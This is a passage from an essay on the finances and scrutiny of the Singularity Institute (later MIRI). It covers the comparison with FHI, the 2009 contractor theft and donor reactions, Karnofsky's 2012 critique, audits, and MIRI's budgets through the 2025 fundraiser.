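A commenter on the examination asked for a similar study of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In September, Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the Singularity Institute with FHI in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* to decide where his own donations would do more good. He used FHI's achievement report and the Singularity Institute's blog and website, since the Singularity Institute had no equivalent report.

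| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 22 journal articles, 34 book chapters, 3 book editions | 15 papers, plus the Sequences |
| Citations | 59, for the journal articles | 1, for the 15 papers |
| Lectures and presentations | 95 | Not counted |
| Organized events | 3 | Annual Summits and several others |
| Funding | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

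Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", though less focused on AI. The difference in money was too small to explain the gap in publications. Reinhart had found that the Singularity Institute paid three salaries in both 2008 and 2009, and Sotala used this to judge that the two organizations had roughly similar numbers of full-time staff for at least part of the period.

The citation counts are weaker evidence than they appear. One article on cognitive enhancement, which had circulated as a draft since 2006, accounted for 39 of FHI's 59 citations. Some of FHI's researchers also worked on subjects far from existential risk, including the philosophy of John Locke. The counts also omit the Sequences, about a million words that Sotala thought might have more influence than all the papers from both groups.

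Muehlhauser considered FHI and the Singularity Institute complementary. Oxford gave FHI credibility, while the Singularity Institute was free to try unusual ways of attracting people. He knew of no other philosophy institute that had published as much important work as quickly as FHI. Shulman estimated that expanding FHI would cost about $200,000 per two-year research appointment. He thought its past hires had been "some hits and some misses" for existential risk. Shulman's comments gave donors more information about what extra money would buy than the Singularity Institute had been able to give GiveWell in February.

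In November 2011, someone who asked the institute about its "perceived and actual lack of rigor" proposed a different test. Yudkowsky had said that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AI in general. The questioner argued that, if so, AI researchers should be able to recognize good work by the institute, yet essentially no academics believed it was doing any. This is a better test than counting papers, although experts can't recognize work they haven't read or that the institute hasn't published.

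Reinhart never found a way to check the research himself. When he later reported a donation to MIRI, he said that its output that year had impressed him but that he lacked the expertise to evaluate the papers.

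## The 2009 theft and later scrutiny by donors

The institute reported on its 2009 Form 990 that it had lost $118,803 to theft, which it attributed to a contractor. Reinhart covered the theft in two sentences of his examination, noting its effect on the closing balance and that the institute was pursuing restitution. He later wrote that the institute appeared to be "managing its cash reserves well", and none of his four suggestions concerned financial controls.

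The theft was large for such a small charity. The institute's budget for the year was $541,080, and Kaj Sotala put its 2009 funding at about $628,000. If the budget figure leaves out the theft, the loss turned a surplus of about $87,000 into a deficit of about $32,000. Without the theft, the institute would have entered 2010 with enough reserves for more than five months of spending instead of about three.

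### What donors learned

Readers of the draft asked how anyone could steal so much, whether the institute had recovered the money, and whether it still trusted contractors with access to more than $100,000. One reader recalled Vassar's December 2009 email as saying that someone had taken advantage of the institute's trust, and that the institute had to limit what it said while legal action was pending. Another reader had found an early report of a much smaller loss and inferred that the institute later discovered more.

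A commenter who seemed to have inside knowledge replied that the case was in criminal court and that the institute had not recovered most of the money. The commenter said that only that one contractor had needed such access for the job, but that the controls on it had obviously been too weak. The commenter thought that only the president and the chief operating officer now had the same access, while others could monitor the accounts.

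According to comments on the examination, board members could check bank transactions online at any time and reviewed them at monthly meetings. Three major recent donors now sat on the board with Vassar and Yudkowsky. The institute had chosen criminal charges over a civil suit to deter others from stealing.

One reader asked for the civil complaint, which would normally be public. After learning that the case was criminal, the reader requested the police report, the contractor's name and the contract, and asked how releasing them could hurt the chance of restitution. Nobody answered that question. The reader suspected that the institute was withholding information because it was embarrassing.

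There are good reasons not to name someone who is awaiting trial, but the institute could have explained how the theft happened and how it was discovered without naming anyone. Instead, donors had to rely on an old email and on commenters who hedged with phrases like "my understanding is".

### What the theft said about the institute's judgment

The same critic found it "totally embarrassing" that a charity devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk. Another reader asked why skill at reducing one sort of risk should imply skill at reducing another.

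The critic gave two reasons. First, if donations to the institute reduce existential risk, losing them increases it. Second, the institute's leaders promoted a way of thinking that was supposed to help people with everyday goals, so failing at an everyday task counted against it. The first reason shows only that the theft did harm by the institute's own standards. The second is more serious, because donors who couldn't evaluate the research had to trust the judgment of the people doing it. Still, this was one incident, and the critic admitted not knowing the details.

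A third commenter blamed a lack of imagination, arguing that careful reasoning only helps people choose between possibilities they have already thought of. Someone agreed and compared the theft to the Apollo 1 fire, quoting a film in which an astronaut explains that everyone had worried about a fire in space and nobody had imagined one on the ground. The comparison is too generous to the institute, because embezzlement is a well-known danger for small charities and foreseeing it didn't take much imagination.

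Other readers worried more about the research than the money. One argued that code isn't much harder to steal than cash, and that an organization studying advanced AI should have security as strict as that of a laboratory handling the most dangerous pathogens. Someone replied, granting that one failure of internal controls is evidence of future ones, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from the institute's other activities. People more often criticized him for being too secretive about it.

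Another commenter was at least 95% confident that the institute would guard code more strictly than its bank accounts, because an old document on Friendly AI programming proposed stricter procedures. The document is weak evidence, since it shows only what someone intended. A better answer was that the institute wasn't yet building an AI and so had little dangerous code to steal.

### Karnofsky's critique

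Holden Karnofsky brought the theft to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. The loss was about 22% of the year's budget, and he wrote that a theft this large shouldn't happen in such a small organization and represented "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He had also seen no satisfactory official account of what happened or where the case stood. He accepted that the institute might have to omit some details, but wanted it to publish as much as it reasonably could.

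Karnofsky probably took the figure from Reinhart's two sentences on the theft. The LessWrong page for the examination lists Karnofsky's critique among the posts that link to it, and both give the amount as $118,803. The status of the case remained hard to follow. One commenter on the draft later recalled, but was not certain, that Luke Muehlhauser had said in 2011 or 2012 that it was going to trial.

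The theft was the last of six reasons Karnofsky gave for doubting the institute's competence, and his case against donating was much broader. He thought that even an AI carefully designed to be Friendly would have more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, because its designers would be relying on an untested theory. He still favored the kind of AI he had described to Tallinn, which he now called a "tool", and still expected the institute's theory to prove irrelevant. He found the institute's arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive, and saw little evidence for its apparent belief that its staff were unusually rational. The institute had passed up chances to test itself, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. Karnofsky still considered existential risk a promising cause. But he believed that withholding money would probably do more for the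 institute's mission than donating, and suggested that committed donors set money aside for other organizations working on the problem.

A donor could reject all of Karnofsky's arguments about AI and still be concerned about the theft. It was the easiest of his complaints to check, and probably the easiest to address.

### The replies

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read the critique before Karnofsky posted it. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky took this as a significant point in the institute's favor.

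One commenter argued that thefts of this size are more common than they appear because many charities never report them. The commenter knew of a charity that had told nobody about a larger theft, since donors would punish it for the theft and give it no credit for its honesty. Someone involved in the decision by the Institute's board replied that the board had expected donors to react that way. It had reported the theft anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly because it didn't want a secret that someone could expose.

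The board deserves some credit for disclosing the theft, since donors who avoid every charity that reports a theft will favor charities that hide them. But a charity filing the full Form 990 must state whether it discovered a material diversion of its assets during the year, so the board couldn't have omitted the theft without answering falsely. Disclosing the theft also doesn't answer Karnofsky's main complaint, that it had been possible at all.

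Muehlhauser responded to that complaint by saying that the institute was changing. He credited much of the early improvement to Amy Willey Labenz, whom the institute had hired in December 2009, the month of Vassar's email. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. Muehlhauser also planned an independent audit. One reader suggested requiring two people to handle any large transfer, perhaps anything over $5,000 or $10,000. Such a rule could stop a theft before it began, which checking past transactions cannot do.

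Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of the changes had cost very little and that he had found them in an introductory book on running a nonprofit. He had no management experience and had solved most problems by reading expert advice, asking people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said. He wanted to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying", because most of its advisors told him when he phoned that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice.

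Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He had known he couldn't run the organization, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded. Donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser and take a risk on him.

These admissions worried one reader more than the management problems themselves. The reader reasoned that if the institute had ignored standard advice on running a charity, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another commenter had watched the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikimedia UK and an Australian music association take years to learn the same lessons, and considered the institute fairly normal. If most young charities are badly run, bad management is weak evidence about whether a charity's ideas are right, though it is still a good reason to worry about what will happen to a donation.

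### The audit

The first full audit that MIRI lists covers 2016, seven years after the theft. In earlier reviews, an outside accountant mainly questioned managers and looked for figures that seemed implausible. An auditor also tests the figures against evidence such as bank records.

Even an audit gives limited protection against theft. In MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, the auditors concluded that the accounts were fair in all material respects, but warned that fraud is harder to detect than error because it can involve forgery or collusion. They examined MIRI's internal controls to plan their work but gave no opinion on whether those controls were effective, so donors can't learn from the audit alone whether someone could steal from MIRI today.

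### Edge, Alcor and the missing update

Reinhart's work encouraged other LessWrong readers to look at charities' finances. One commenter asked whether anyone had done a similar analysis of Alcor or the Cryonics Institute, which preserve people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The commenter thought such an analysis could be "the difference between life and death for many of us".

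Tax returns are more useful for judging a cryonics organization than for judging the Singularity Institute. Alcor has to keep its patients frozen for decades or longer, so its solvency is a large part of what its members pay for. Gwern looked briefly at Alcor's returns and found that it was losing about $700,000 a year as of 2008.

Reinhart, himself an Alcor member, was willing to do the work but wanted a break first, because the examination had taken up much of his spare time and he was behind on his guitar practice. Other readers offered to pay for it. A LessWrong post on Alcor's finances appeared on 12 July 2011, and one on the filings of Edge, a website where scientists and other thinkers publish essays, followed on 6 September. One commenter said they had enjoyed spending an evening on Edge's filings, mostly trying to solve minor puzzles such as who the donors were. They encouraged others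 to try it and said they needn't be as thorough as Reinhart.

Reinhart never added the 2010 figures he had promised. He had expected to finish within a week, but the post still has his note that the work is in progress and, below it, his statement that he doesn't have the 2010 return. Donors can now find that return on MIRI's site, which has its returns from 2000 onward, including the two he couldn't get.

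### Reinhart's donation and MIRI's finances since

Reinhart commented "Donation sent" under *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015). MIRI (2015) opened the fundraiser on 1 December and planned to run it for the month, so he probably donated that December. He thought MIRI's concepts for dividing up the problem of AI safety had "really moved forward".

By then MIRI was giving donors much of what Reinhart had asked for in 2011. It broke down its planned annual budget of $1,825,000 as follows:

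| Planned spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing research staff and contractors | $700,000 |
| New research staff | $150,000 |
| Administrative staff | $475,000 |
| Office rent and other business costs | $250,000 |
| Workshops and other research events | $250,000 |

MIRI also had enough money for twelve months, the reserve Reinhart had recommended. It explained what it would do with more, from maintaining its current work at $150,000 to expanding into new lines of research at $6 million. It had no such plans when GiveWell asked in 2011. One reader of the 2015 appeal praised MIRI's openness about its spending and donated $89.

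The accounts for 2025 show a much larger organization that is spending down its reserves, as the figures from MIRI show:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $2,065,433 | $4,582,028 |
| Spending on research | $3,249,353 | $1,759,293 |
| Spending on outreach | $1,758,514 | $3,804,017 |
| Management and fundraising | $1,473,253 | $2,092,332 |
| Total spending | $6,481,120 | $7,655,642 |
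| Net assets at year end | $15,242,215 | $12,369,862 |

Reinhart's balance check still works on these figures after one adjustment. Adding 2025 income to the opening balance and subtracting spending gives $12,168,601, which is $201,261 less than the closing balance MIRI reported. According to the notes, the entire gap comes from a new accounting rule that required MIRI to revalue its cryptocurrency at the start of the year. In 2011, Reinhart had to guess at the cause of a mismatch a third of that size.

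MIRI ended 2025 with about 19 months of spending in reserve, compared with roughly three at the end of 2009, but it had spent more than it took in for two years in a row. Research also fell from half of its spending to less than a quarter, while outreach rose from 27% to 50%. That shift would matter to a donor who had given to MIRI for its technical research, as Reinhart seems to have done in 2015.

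MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019 at the end of 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individual supporters gave $1,802,437, and matching funds were to bring the total to $3,409,437. This was the best fundraising result in MIRI's history but only about 57% of its $6 million goal. The total would cover a little over five months of spending at the 2025 rate. Almost half of it was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so MIRI still relied heavily on a large donor, as it did when Reinhart warned about this in 2011.

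MIRI recorded $1,471,502 in contributions for all of 2025, less than individual supporters gave in the fundraiser alone. It may have counted some of the gifts as grants or recorded them in 2026.

Donors have also continued to ask what the money produces. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraising, one commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the past several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had kept most of its work private because publishing it might be dangerous. Large private donors might accept this, the commenter thought, but it was a poor way to raise money from the public. The commenter suggested that MIRI could at least describe the projects that weren't too dangerous to discuss and say what they had cost.
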